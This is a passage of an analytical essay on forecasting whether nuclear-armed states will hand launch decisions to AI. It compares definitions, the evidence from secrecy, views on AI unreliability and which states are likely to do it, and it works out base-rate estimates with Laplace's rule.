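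Leaders may act on such numbers anyway. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. That fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The Russians withdrew from the city in November, so nobody could check the estimate. An equally uncheckable forecast that a rival is about to automate its nuclear launches might lead a government to automate its own.

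Launch automation is in one respect easier to forecast than nuclear use. A government has to build the system first, and its engineers, budgets and test launches can leave traces for years beforehand, whereas a leader in a crisis can order a strike within minutes.

### What counts as an automated launch

Most analysts who write about automated launches don't estimate how likely they are. They disagree over definitions, secrecy, technical reliability, political will and the choice of base rate, and the disagreement over definitions makes some of the others harder to see.

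Rendall and colleagues call the Soviet dead hand a precedent for automating launch decisions. That is fair if automating most of the steps counts, but officers in the bunker probably still had to approve the launch. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of...* also uses a broad category, which covers governments that "partly" delegate launch decisions to AI and might include a president who always follows a program's advice.

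At the other end, RUSI published the view that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation and bargaining, and that machines making launch decisions are less important. Someone who holds this view can agree with Rethink Priorities about every system governments will build and still say that no machine will decide to launch.

Forecasts made in words rather than numbers add to the confusion. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls lethal fully autonomous weapons "a relatively remote possibility". By the Pentagon's definition, Israel's Harpy has been an autonomous weapon since the 1990s, so Chatham House must have meant something narrower. "Remote" is also hard to turn into a number. Williams and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which readers took the phrase "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

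### How much silence proves

Singer treats the lack of nuclear projects among published Chinese military requests as a sign that Beijing is not pursuing automated launches. That lack would be weak evidence to the forecaster who gave Chinese integration a 15 percent chance of becoming public. Wehsener and colleagues similarly note that the public is more likely to hear about a large integration than about one inside a component.

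The second view is stronger for software inside existing equipment, which a government could install without new buildings or flight tests, than for a complete launch system. Perimeter's existence, for example, became public within a decade of entering service, although the extent of human control over such a system could stay secret for much longer.

### Does unreliable AI make automation less likely?

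Almost everyone in this debate thinks current AI is too unreliable to be trusted with launching nuclear weapons, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Singer, in AI Frontiers, expects unreliability to keep governments from delegating launch decisions to AI. He cites the lack of training data and the long struggle to make AI resist deliberate deception. Rethink Priorities calls the same weakness brittleness and argues that it would make delegation dangerous, because a brittle system might launch when its owners would not want it to.

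Both can be right if governments understand the weakness, because then the danger is large but few will take the risk. The disagreement is about whether leaders would notice the weakness in time. Rendall and colleagues are pessimistic. They allow that AI might make more rational decisions than people do, but warn that its abilities improve unevenly, so a system that does very well on most tasks could still miss something any person would grasp. Its success on other tasks might then persuade a government to trust it too soon.

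The nuclear specialists in IST's survey were more willing to trust programs whose logic engineers can trace than generative models such as chatbots, which several said could never earn that trust. That view rules out a language model as commander, but it does little to rule out automatic retaliation, which needs only simple circuits that are easy to trace.

### Which leaders would do it?

Singer expects leaders everywhere to keep the launch decision for themselves, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders in all the weaker nuclear states would. Some of IST's respondents worried that one of those states might build an AI-enabled dead hand that malfunctions.

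American politics currently favours Singer's side. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out a proposal to bar it from nuclear targeting. Singer overstates section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement by calling them prohibitions, but he accepts that governments could change or ignore them, and he bases his argument more on leaders' self-interest.

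The two sides disagree less than they seem to if Singer is thinking mainly of large powers and Rendall and colleagues of the weakest nuclear states. Suppose, for illustration, that each of eight nuclear states has a 0.5 percent chance of automating a launch in the next ten years and that North Korea has a 5 percent chance. An analyst of American policy would then be right to call the idea far-fetched, even though the chance that at least one of the nine states automates a launch would be almost 9 percent if their decisions are independent. If one state's system frightened a rival into building another, the chance of several such systems would be higher than independence implies.

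### Which history to use

With so little direct evidence, the starting point matters a great deal. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has not occurred in *n* years, the rule gives this chance of at least one occurrence in the next *m* years:

P = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

If no state has had an autonomous launch system in the 81 years since 1945, the chance that one will have it in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 92, or about 11 percent. Other defensible ways of counting give very different answers.

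| How to count | Record so far | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year since 1945, with Perimeter excluded | None in 81 years | 11% |
| Every year since 1945, with Perimeter as one case | One in 81 years | 21% |
| Each nuclear state's years separately | None in about 520 state-years | 15% |
| Only the years since Perimeter entered service in 1985, with Perimeter excluded | None in 41 years | 19% |
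| Only the years since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 | None in 4 years | 67% |

The second row gives the chance of a further system because, if Perimeter was fully automatic and is still in service, an automated launch system already exists. The third row is higher than the first because more states have nuclear weapons now than for most of the period. The last row mostly reflects how little evidence four years provide.

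The rule also assumes, before any evidence, that the event has a 50 percent chance of happening in its first year, which is absurd for a computer launching nuclear weapons in 1946. Jeffreys' prior, another standard starting assumption, puts more weight on very low probabilities and lowers the 11 percent estimate to about 6 percent.

Choosing between these counts means deciding why the event hasn't happened. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) discuss a similar question about why none of the smaller wars of the Cold War grew into a war between the great powers. They think the risk was high but governments managed it, sometimes only just, with the help of direct communication and hours in which to decide. If AI takes away those hours, the Cold War record becomes a poor guide. They also decline to quantify the chance of losing control of AI because the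 result would be falsely precise.

The 81-year record is fairly informative about automatic retaliation. Soviet engineers could build the equipment by the 1980s, but their leaders turned down the fully automatic version, so reluctance explains at least part of that record. The record shows little about what leaders will do about autonomous launch decisions once a machine seems able to read intelligence reports and judge a crisis well, because for most of that time no computer could have done so even badly.

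IST's respondents evidently see nuclear weapons as a separate case. While 96 percent of them wanted humans to make every nuclear decision, only 56 percent wanted a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Some forecasters might prefer to base their estimates on drones, where armies automated the final approach within a few years. Drone crews automate because they lose contact with their drones, which are cheap to replace, and they usually lose only one drone or one target if something goes wrong. A government that fears losing contact with its nuclear forces has a similar reason to automate, but a single mistake could lead to the country's destruction.
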